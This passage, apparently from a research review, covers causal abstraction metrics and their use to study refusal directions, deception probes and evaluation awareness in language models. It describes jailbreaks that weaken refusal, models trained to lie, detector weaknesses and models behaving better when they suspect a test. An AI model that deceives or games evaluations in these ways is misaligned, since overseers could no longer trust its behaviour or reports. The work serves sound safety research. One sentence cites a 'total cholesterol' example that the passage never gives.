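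SAVAR is simple, though, and methods that succeed on it may fail on more realistic data. CDSD did well on SAVAR but failed when Hickman and colleagues trained it on the output of a full climate model. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Nathaniel and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader set of tests. They use thousands of systems of equations, many nonlinear or noisy, and two idealised climate models, all with known causal graphs.

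### A light tunnel

Simulated data can also suit a method too well, because the people who invent a method often write the simulation that tests it. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods on a physical device instead, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, and a method has to recover these five inputs from the pictures and sensor readings.

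The physics is simple. The amount of light that reaches the camera is proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles and β is a small constant for the light that always leaks through. The pictures contain enough information to work out all five inputs, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could do it reliably.

The researchers tried three methods, each of which also receives some help.

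- *Contrastive* learning gets pictures from several settings. In one, the inputs vary normally, and in each of the others the experimenters shift the average of a single input. The learned variables had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true inputs. On pictures from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel, the figure was 0.89.
- *Multiview* learning compares two kinds of measurement and looks for the causes they share. It recovered the colours from the pictures and light sensors. It failed to recover the filters' angles from the pictures and angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly.
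- CITRIS uses a sequence of pictures and knows which input the experimenters changed at each step. Its variables explained on average only 9% of the variance in the inputs they were meant to represent, and 12% in the simulation.

Noise probably explains the first failure. The contrastive method assumes that the same inputs always give the same picture, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds errors. The method's estimate of the causal links between the inputs also changed greatly from one random start to the next. Noise can't be the main problem for the other two methods, which did about as badly without it. Gamella and colleagues first reproduced the original papers' results on artificial data, and they searched widely for good settings, but they can't rule out that a different network design or more data would help.

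An artificial network's activations are normally an exact function of its input, so the contrastive method's trouble with noise should matter less there. Training failures are more worrying, because identifiability proofs assume that training finds the best solution. The tunnel also tests only how causes turn into measurements. A computer program set the causal links among the five inputs, so the tunnel can't show whether the methods' assumptions about such links hold in nature.

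### When is a coarse explanation right?

A correct answer for the tunnel is a list of five numbers, but it is less clear what a correct explanation of a chip or a language model would be. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which discusses the microprocessor study, proposes that such an explanation should summarise the computation faithfully and concisely.

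*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of the first requirement. Let M be the detailed system, E the coarse explanation and τ the abstraction map. For every intervention x on the detailed system that has a coarse counterpart τ(x), the explanation is exact if

τ(M(do(x))) = E(do(τ(x))).

An experimenter can intervene on the detailed system, let it run and then coarsen the result, or coarsen the intervention first and then run the explanation. Both routes must give the same answer.

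In a small circuit that adds two bits, the detailed states are voltages. The abstraction map turns voltages between −0.5 and 0.5 volts into 0 and those between 4.5 and 5.5 volts into 1, and gives other voltages no coarse value. According to the explanation, the "sum" wire is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose an experimenter sets the inputs to 4.7 and 0.2 volts. On the detailed route, the circuit settles with the sum wire at, say, 4.9 volts, which the map turns into 1. On the coarse route, the map turns the inputs into 1 and 0, and the explanation also gives 1 for the sum wire.

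Setting the first input to 5.3 volts must lead to the same coarse result as setting it to 4.7, so the equation includes the requirement that total cholesterol did not meet. The equation also requires the effect to match the explanation's prediction at every intermediate step and at the end.

Real explanations are rarely exact, so researchers measure how far apart the two sides are. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define the *causal abstraction error* as

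average of d(E(do(τ(x))), τ(M(do(x)))),

where d is the distance between the two answers and the average is over randomly chosen interventions. An experimenter can start from the detailed system and coarsen each intervention, or choose a coarse value first and then pick a random detailed state that matches it. Some earlier measures took the largest distance instead of the average. The largest is much harder to estimate from a sample, but it doesn't let many good cases hide a bad one.

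An explanation usually leaves out most of the system, which implies that the omitted parts make no difference. Méloux and colleagues therefore add a *faithfulness test*. In some trials, they also replace the values of the omitted parts with random ones. If the explanation is right, this should change nothing, so any change adds to the error.

They also prove that the total error across levels is at most the sum of the errors between successive levels, if the interventions at each level match and d is a standard distance between probability distributions. Suppose a description of a chip in terms of gates has an error of 0.02 relative to one in terms of transistors, and a description in terms of instructions has an error of 0.03 relative to the one in terms of gates. The error of the instruction description relative to the transistor description is then at most 0.05.

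### Ten systems and six planted faults

Méloux and colleagues collected ten systems with accepted explanations to find out which measures can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. The systems are a gas, a population of predators and prey, two models of spreading heat, a magnet, a network of genes, two small circuits, a transformer built to sort numbers, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The researchers then broke each explanation or system in known ways and tried more than thirty measures, including ordinary prediction error, probe accuracy, and the dynamic consistency test that Grosse-Wentrup's team used on worms.

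Measures based on interventions were the most reliable at separating right explanations from wrong ones. Six further tests used small artificial systems, each with a fault that is invisible in ordinary data or appears only under particular interventions. The table compares the accuracy of interchange interventions (swaps) with the causal abstraction error.

| Planted fault | Swaps | Error without faithfulness test | Error with faithfulness test |
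|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two left-out switches turn the output on when exactly one of them is on | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The explanation gets a middle value wrong, and a later step makes up for it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation says x affects y through m, but x affects each separately | Caught | Caught | Caught |
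| The explanation is wrong only for a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation says x affects m and y separately, but x affects y through m | Missed | Caught | Caught |

A swap test can miss an error in an explanation's middle value. Suppose the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation says m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. In each, copying m from a run with x = 4 into another run gives z = 11, so the explanation passes the test. Setting m directly to 6 reveals the error, because the system then gives z = 9 and the explanation gives z = 7.

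The two switches show why the faithfulness test has to disturb several parts independently. Turning both on has no effect, so a researcher who always changed them together would conclude that they don't matter. If each is set at random, exactly one is on half the time, and the researcher can see the effect.

Two of the swap results are the reverse of what one would expect, probably because of how the benchmark carries out its swaps. Copying m between ordinary runs should expose the last fault in the table, because y then changes in the system but not in the explanation. It should not expose an error at a value that no ordinary run produces. With the usual definition of a swap, the total would still be two out of six.

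The faults are good evidence for the faithfulness test, but the ten larger systems add little, because in most of them the abstraction map leaves out nothing that the test could disturb. Méloux and colleagues count two exceptions, the gene network and one of the circuits, but elsewhere they describe the circuit as having no left-out parts.

The benchmark also doesn't meet Jonas and Kording's challenge, although it includes their chip. Its three descriptions of the 6502 (transistors, gates and instructions) all give the same register values, so the map between them is almost trivial. A harder test would give a method only the transistors and require it to find the registers. Méloux and colleagues made all the maps by hand, and their error measure can only score a map that somebody supplies. Their coarse explanations are also all deterministic, but an explanation of a language model's lies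 would probably have to be probabilistic.

### How many interventions are enough?

Suppose an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of cases, and an experimenter picks cases at random. The chance that n interventions all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the experimenter needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Share of cases where the explanation is wrong | Interventions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 30 interventions |
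|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

Méloux and colleagues checked this relation on transformers built to rank the numbers in a list. They gave the explanation a fault that appears only when the first number is the smallest, which happens once in ℓ cases for a list of length ℓ. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to ℓ, as expected. That number depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network.

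They also report that 30 interventions are enough for most of their systems. This works because most of the planted faults show up often. In the 6502, for example, they fixed the accumulator's highest bit at zero, which alters half of all the values it can hold. Thirty interventions would usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred cases.

The behaviour that safety researchers worry about most may be much rarer than that. If a model deceives its user in one conversation in 10,000, and an explanation of its honesty fails only in those conversations, random testing needs about 30,000 interventions. This assumes that the experimenter can recognise a failure. If the outputs are noisy, one odd result proves little, so more interventions are needed.

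Averaging the error makes the problem worse. Méloux and colleagues count an explanation as valid if its error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.10. An explanation that is completely wrong in 1% of cases and perfect in the rest has an error of 0.01, so it passes no matter how many interventions the experimenter runs. For rare behaviour, researchers should look at individual failures and report the worst ones alongside the average.

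Researchers can also choose cases where failure is more likely. If a fifth of a set of specially written prompts make the model deceive, and the explanation fails whenever it does, 14 interventions give a 95% chance of finding a failure. Méloux and colleagues suggest developing methods that choose interventions adaptively in this way. This reduces the number of interventions only for failures that somebody suspects. Finding failures in situations that nobody thought to write a prompt for still requires a large random sample.

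### Maps that can match anything

The abstraction map is given in all these tests, but researchers have to search for it in a language model. Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows other maps, and a network might well store a concept in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the map can be any reversible function.

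They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs lead to different activations and that, for every possible output, some activations make the later layers produce it.

A simple example shows roughly why. Suppose a network receives two digits, so there are 100 possible inputs and 100 distinct patterns of activation. Someone claims that the network first computes which digit is larger. A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table, labelling each of the 100 patterns with the larger digit. When the experimenter changes that label, the map can return whichever activations make the later layers produce the output expected under the claim. The claim then passes every swap because of the map, even if the network never compares the digits. Claims that the network computes the smaller digit,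 or whether the digits add up to a prime number, would pass just as well.

Experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested networks with random weights on deciding whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both unmatched. With nonlinear maps, more than 80% of swaps gave the predicted output. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

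Flexible maps also hid real differences between layers. In the task with pairs, the original search with rotations found the algorithm more easily in the first layer than in later ones. With more flexible maps, that difference disappeared. A claim that a model represents deception "in layer 20" could therefore depend on the kind of map as much as on the model.

The dilemma in the paper's title is which maps to allow. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly, and growing evidence suggests that some such concepts exist. But if they allow any map, they learn nothing from finding one that works. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

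Méloux and colleagues propose restrictions that make it harder for a contrived map to pass, though they accept that a sufficiently contrived one still could. Each detailed variable may belong to only one coarse variable, so that the map can't use the same activation for two purposes. They also propose that experimenters disturb the parts the map leaves out and intervene on several coarse variables at once, since a map that works for each one separately may fail for the combination.

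Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the complexity of the map needed does carry information about the network. Researchers could fix a series of maps in advance, from rotations to flexible networks, and report the score for each one on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. If a simple map gives a match for a deception variable in the trained model but not in the random copy, the match probably reflects something the model has learned. A match that only the most flexible map produces, and that appears in both networks, comes from the map itself.

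## Finding refusal, deception and evaluation awareness in language models

Safety researchers would like to tell from a model's activations whether it is about to refuse, is deceiving someone or suspects it is being tested. The same questions apply to each concept. Which effect defines it? Do all the activations with the same label have that effect? Does setting the variable change behaviour as predicted, and would a null model do as well? Is the right answer known? The evidence is best for refusal, partly because anyone can see whether a model has refused.

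### Refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each model that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

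The researchers chose each direction with one set of prompts and tested it on others, so the result isn't circular. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model to check whether the reply was unsafe. Nobody has comparable evidence for deception or evaluation awareness from changing the variable both ways in so many models.

But the experiment doesn't show what the direction stands for. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and accept nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. The steering vector in the arithmetic network had the same fault, because it changed both the sum and the third number.

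#### Harmful, or just refused?

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases in which a model accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which also contains standard markers after the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted it, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

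This produced a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the two belong together if refusal is the only effect considered. The researchers then followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Measuring this second effect therefore separated the two directions, much as a second effect does in the total cholesterol example.

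The result for harmfulness is more convincing than the result for refusal, because the harmfulness direction otherwise causes refusal but here produced an agreeable "Certainly". The refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is also a refusing word. A direction that merely favours such words would have the same effect whether or not the model judged the request harmful. Reversing the question, so that "No" means the request is harmful, would show whether this explains the result.

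Some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, so a detector based on the harmfulness signal can still identify them. For jailbreaks that use persuasion on the model Qwen2, such a detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

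#### Eleven ways to say no

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some of the requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

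Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything. The model should have refused only half of the 200 test prompts, so its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Features chosen at random had much weaker effects.

The directions did change the wording of the refusals. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, and the direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. All 11 directions therefore belong in one group if the effect is whether the model refuses, but in several if the effect is the reason it gives.

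Lowering the variable had a different result from raising it. After the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or addressed to a human. Someone who only increased refusal would not have found this difference. Joad and colleagues explain both results by the sparse autoencoder features involved in refusal. The 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and each kind also has some of its own.

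*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach, searching for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a *cone*, made up of every combination

v = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero,

of k basic directions at right angles to one another. The paper reports cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, after checking 256 directions sampled from each cone. But the search selected directions for their effect on refusal, so some could work through dormant pathways. Right angles don't guarantee separate mechanisms either. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that identifying distinct mechanisms also requires taking nonlinear effects into account.

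#### What the decision depends on

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, refuses requests based on everything it has learned about right and wrong or only on a narrow signal of harm. The study found three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text, and swapped increasingly large parts of the space they span between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. The effect on the model's moral judgements grew as more of the space was swapped, but the effect on its refusals stopped growing once the swap included a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral space.

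The result may not hold for other models. In a smaller comparison, Llama's refusals depended on broader moral content, and there were too few examples to draw a conclusion about Qwen.

The study is unusually careful about null models. Just before the reply begins, the activations of each of its four models vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and unrelated directions often look similar in so small a space. Known moral directions should have scored high on a measure of moral content at that point, but they scored 0.40–0.47, below the 0.56 that the null model could produce. A low score for refusal would therefore not have shown that refusal lacks moral content, so Reblitz-Richardson rejected the measure there.

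In a second comparison at the same point, the study detected no link between OLMo-3's directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement. This does not support the paper's interpretation that the two are actively separated. Their cosine similarity was 0.10, while the null model's 95th percentile was 0.41. If the null values are normally distributed around zero, unrelated directions would be that close to a right angle about a third of the time.

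Refusal is thus a usable macro-variable for the narrow purpose of predicting how often a model will refuse when researchers raise that variable. Harmfulness is a better variable for detecting dangerous requests, and explaining why a model declined requires a finer variable than either.

### Deception

Several recent studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present a true statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train a simple classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the activations for the last five tokens of the statement. The classifier might, for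 example, get the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true, so it has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

The original probe had an AUC above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of the probe, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. They then tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies from the model Gemma 2 9B.

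| Probe | Average AUC over ten collections |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative | 0.721 |
| Best match for each collection | 0.797 |

The last figure is probably too optimistic for new data, because the researchers picked the best of many probes using the same replies they scored it on. They present it as a ceiling, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that matched probes could reach it when developers know the type of deception in advance. On one collection, in which prompts pressed the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, the original probe scored 0.374, which means it rated honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones more often than not.

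They conclude that deception is too varied for one probe, and that developers should decide which kind worries them and train a probe for it. This in effect splits the variable, as others did with refusal. The advice is good for a known threat, but it doesn't help with a kind of deception that nobody has anticipated.

Probes also respond to things that merely resemble deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which probes flagged fiction and role-play. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, such as "The sky is not blue". Using two directions, one for truth and one for negation, works better.

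#### False alarms

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

If those rates applied to 100,000 replies, of which 100 were deceptive, the looser setting would catch about 57 of the deceptive replies and falsely flag about 2,000 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. The stricter setting would halve the false flags but catch only 19 deceptive replies, so an even smaller share of its flags would be correct. Such a probe could select replies for closer review, but a flag alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that a reply was deceptive.

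The probe in *AgentDecept* also can't measure the intent behind the replies, because Gemini wrote them and the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the text afterward. The probe can detect signs of falsification in the text, but not a plan that existed only inside Gemini.

Setting the threshold is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled over many ordinary replies instead of from each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

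#### Deceiving, erring or playing a part

All these scores depend on labels that may be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. The paper defines this as systematically trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something, which excludes mistakes and reflexes. A poker player's bluff counts because it depends on what an opponent will think, but a stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the insect.

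Role-play is harder to classify. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the reply as a scene, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would count the denial as dishonest, but the model may have been acting a part rather than trying to deceive anyone.

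A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

Some cases could be labeled both obedience and deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the model judges the harm to be low, it is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. The model is obeying whoever wrote the instructions, but its reply could still mislead a user. Researchers have to specify whether the effect they are studying is a false statement, a misled reader or an attempt to mislead,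 because a probe could be accurate for one and inaccurate for the others.

#### Lies with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the most informative test so far. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of motive. They trained 13 *model organisms*, models with a deliberately planted behaviour, and checked that each one's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One kind denies knowing the user's gender but treats the user as a woman, for example by using feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. On new tasks of this sort, the organisms built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief 78% of the time.

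The table compares three detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies from prompts | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
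| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that this score is partly an artefact, because they had kept only organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The first probe's performance collapsed partly because of its threshold. Its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the trained lies still tended to score higher than honest replies, but a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. Examples of the new lies would help to reset the threshold, but a developer looking for unknown lies has none. The "Did you lie?" probe seems to have failed for a different reason. It scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the gender secret and much less when training did, so the training probably changed the signal.

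Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. That is encouraging, though nobody trained the models to evade the detectors. Researchers can also test detectors only on lies that are already detectable in at least one way, because showing that a model organism is lying requires some method that reveals its belief.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The evidence that these detectors find a causal macro-variable is even weaker, because their scores measure only how well a probe predicts a label. The belief probe in the small transformer predicted its label almost perfectly but didn't control the output.

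### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than afterwards. This change in behaviour is what matters, but researchers usually start from what the model writes. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, which researchers call *verbalised* awareness. It is harder to find out whether a model can suspect a test without writing so.

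Developers look for an internal sign of evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic took directions from pairs of prompts, one calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real, and from sparse autoencoder features related to tests. When Anthropic steered against these directions, the model mentioned tests less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

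Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. Suppression reportedly raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in the models before it.

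These results have two possible explanations. Suppression may reveal how the model behaves when it doesn't register a request as a possible test. Or, as Anthropic suggests, registering that possibility may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use. In that case, suppression damages a useful ability and makes the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test. One could collect realistic misuse requests that don't set off the internal sign, and check whether the model cooperates with them as often as under suppression.

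According to the same summary, Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of audit scenarios, so its behaviour in the other 71% is more reliable. That inference holds only if the detector misses few cases. More recently, Anthropic (2026) reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. A model can represent the difference without acting on it, so a probe that accurately separates tests from real use isn't enough to show that the model games tests.

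#### What control vectors show

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared a vector for evaluation awareness with matched random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the evaluation-awareness vector, which is the difference between test and deployment prompts, changed the model's results on three separate tasks, and the random vectors reproduced none of these changes. Steering with the evaluation-awareness vector also slightly lowered the model's general accuracy.

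Random vectors are a weak null model because they have no meaning. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a stricter comparison and found that, in GPT-OSS-20b, vectors for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as vectors for scheming. A vector can therefore have a larger effect than random vectors without being specific to the concept it is named after. For instance, both vectors might make the model pay more attention to what the prompt's writer wants.

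Evaluation awareness may also be several different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared measures of it across models and found a significant correlation between only one pair. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the cues shift from format to context as models grow. A small model that reacts to multiple-choice questions and a large one that notices an implausible story could both count as aware of a test, but a developer would need different remedies for them.

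To check a method against a known answer, researchers have to build that answer into a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker in situations it treats as tests. Telling the model that the scenario was a test made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not a test reduced the marker's frequency to near zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test. "Not a test" and "deployment" are therefore different values, although researchers often treat them as the same when they write contrasting prompts. The best steering vectors controlled the marker less well than a sentence in the prompt did, so a weak response to a vector is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

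### A proposed study of evaluation awareness

The following design, which is proposed but untested, applies causal feature learning to evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness suits the method because researchers can vary the signs that the model is being tested while keeping the request the same, then count the resulting behaviour. They also don't have to decide in advance which activations represent awareness.

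The experiment would use 300 requests that offer a model some opportunity to misbehave, such as breaking a stated rule to finish a task. Each request would appear in 12 settings, which combine two formats (multiple choice or ordinary conversation), three statements of purpose (a test, real use or none given) and two levels of realism. The model would reply 50 times to each of the 3,600 prompts.

The **cause** is the fine-grained state x, which is the list of activations in one middle layer at the last token of the prompt, minus the average for the same request over all 12 settings. Without this subtraction, the groups would mainly reflect the subject of the request, much as the seasons can dominate climate data.

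**Effect.** The effect y records whether a reply breaks the rule, helps with misuse, or states something that the model contradicts when asked neutrally. For each prompt, y is the rate of each outcome over the 50 replies, again minus the request's average. It excludes mentions of a test, because steering can stop a model from mentioning tests without changing anything else it does, but these mentions can help to name the groups later.

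**Groups.** Researchers would train a model to predict y from x on 200 of the requests, and cluster its predictions into eight groups. They would then merge groups if none of their outcome rates differ by more than five percentage points, a threshold fixed before looking at the data. They would repeat the analysis with other layers, random starts and numbers of groups, and use the remaining 100 requests, written by different people, to check that the groups still predict behaviour.

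Researchers should first test the whole procedure on a model organism for which they know the correct answer. They would train this model so that two unrelated cues, such as a phrase and a file name, both make it follow rules more strictly, while a third cue has no effect. The method should put the first two cues in one group and ignore the third. If it can't, there would be little reason to trust its results on an ordinary model.

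#### Confirming interventions

The groups would still be observational, because activations at earlier tokens could affect both x and the behaviour.

Suppose the method finds one group of prompts in which the model keeps to the rules and another in which it breaks them more often. The researchers would take a prompt from the second group and replace its activations with those from first-group prompts that make the same request in several different settings. The rate of rule-breaking should fall to the first group's level, and by about the same amount whether the source was a multiple-choice question or an openly labelled test. The reverse swap should raise the rate, and swaps within a group should change nothing.

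If about half of the replies break the rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points requires about 1,600 replies in each group. Rare misbehaviour would also need targeted prompts because, as explained earlier, sampling enough examples without them would take too many replies.

The swapped states should also stay close to natural ones. For comparisons with added vectors, the researchers could scale each vector to the typical size of the activations, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did with six open models.

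#### Null models

Shuffling the 12 settings within each request and repeating the whole analysis would show how many groups appear when the settings make no difference. This is stricter than shuffling everything because it preserves the differences between requests. A second set of prompts could vary only irrelevant details, such as the greeting or the date, and should produce a single group.

The interventions also need controls. Comparing them with random directions of equal size would rule out general disruption as the cause of the effect, and comparing them with directions for sycophancy, harmfulness and fiction would test whether the effect is specific to evaluation awareness. The comparison with harmfulness is especially important because it bears on Anthropic's suggestion that suspecting a test helps the model recognise misuse.

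#### What would count against the concept

Several results would count against evaluation awareness as a single causal macro-variable:

- The groups predict behaviour on the held-out requests no better than groups from shuffled data do.
- The groups follow one cue, such as multiple-choice format, and ignore openly labelled tests.
- Sources from the same group change behaviour by clearly different amounts.
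- Swaps of sycophancy or harmfulness reproduce the effect.
- The model's behaviour is the same in all 12 settings, even though a probe can tell the settings apart.

A failed swap at one layer would be less decisive, because the model might hold the information at other tokens. The researchers should repeat the swap there before rejecting the concept. If different signs of a test led to different behaviour, the researchers should split the concept, as with harmfulness and refusal. A developer would then learn which signs to remove from a test to make its results more reliable.

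## Rechecking a variable when the system changes

Even if the proposed study found clear groups for evaluation awareness, it would have found them only in one version of one model. Developers update their models, and users give them new kinds of input. A variable that passed every test on the old system can fail in three ways. The fine-grained states that correspond to a value can change, for example when different neurons come to represent the same place in a maze. The effect of a value can change even though researchers still measure the value correctly. Or one value can turn out to cover several states with different effects, because the earlier data contained mostly one of them.

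### A fixed threshold in a warming ocean

NOAA replaced its official El Niño index in 2026 because the effect of a given value had changed. The old index compared the sea surface temperature in the Niño 3.4 region with a 30-year average for the same place and time of year. An event counted as a full El Niño if the index was at least +0.5 °C for five consecutive overlapping three-month periods. NOAA moved the 30-year window forward every five years, and each move changed the values for the most recent 15 years.

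WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026) puts the warming of the tropical oceans at about 0.11 °C per decade. Over 30 years that adds up to about 0.3 °C, more than half the threshold. Because the window lags behind this warming, El Niño becomes easier to declare and La Niña harder.

This matters because the extra warmth doesn't have the same effect as an El Niño. The tropical oceans as a whole set the temperature high in the tropical atmosphere, which differs little from place to place, so rain clouds form where the sea is warm compared with the rest of the tropics. Warming all of the tropics evenly therefore doesn't move rain towards the central Pacific the way an El Niño does. A reading of +0.5 °C against a fixed baseline has a different effect now than it had in 1960, so the old index breaks the rule that equal coarse values should have equal effects.

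The new index subtracts the warming of the whole tropics:

relative index = (N − T) × s.

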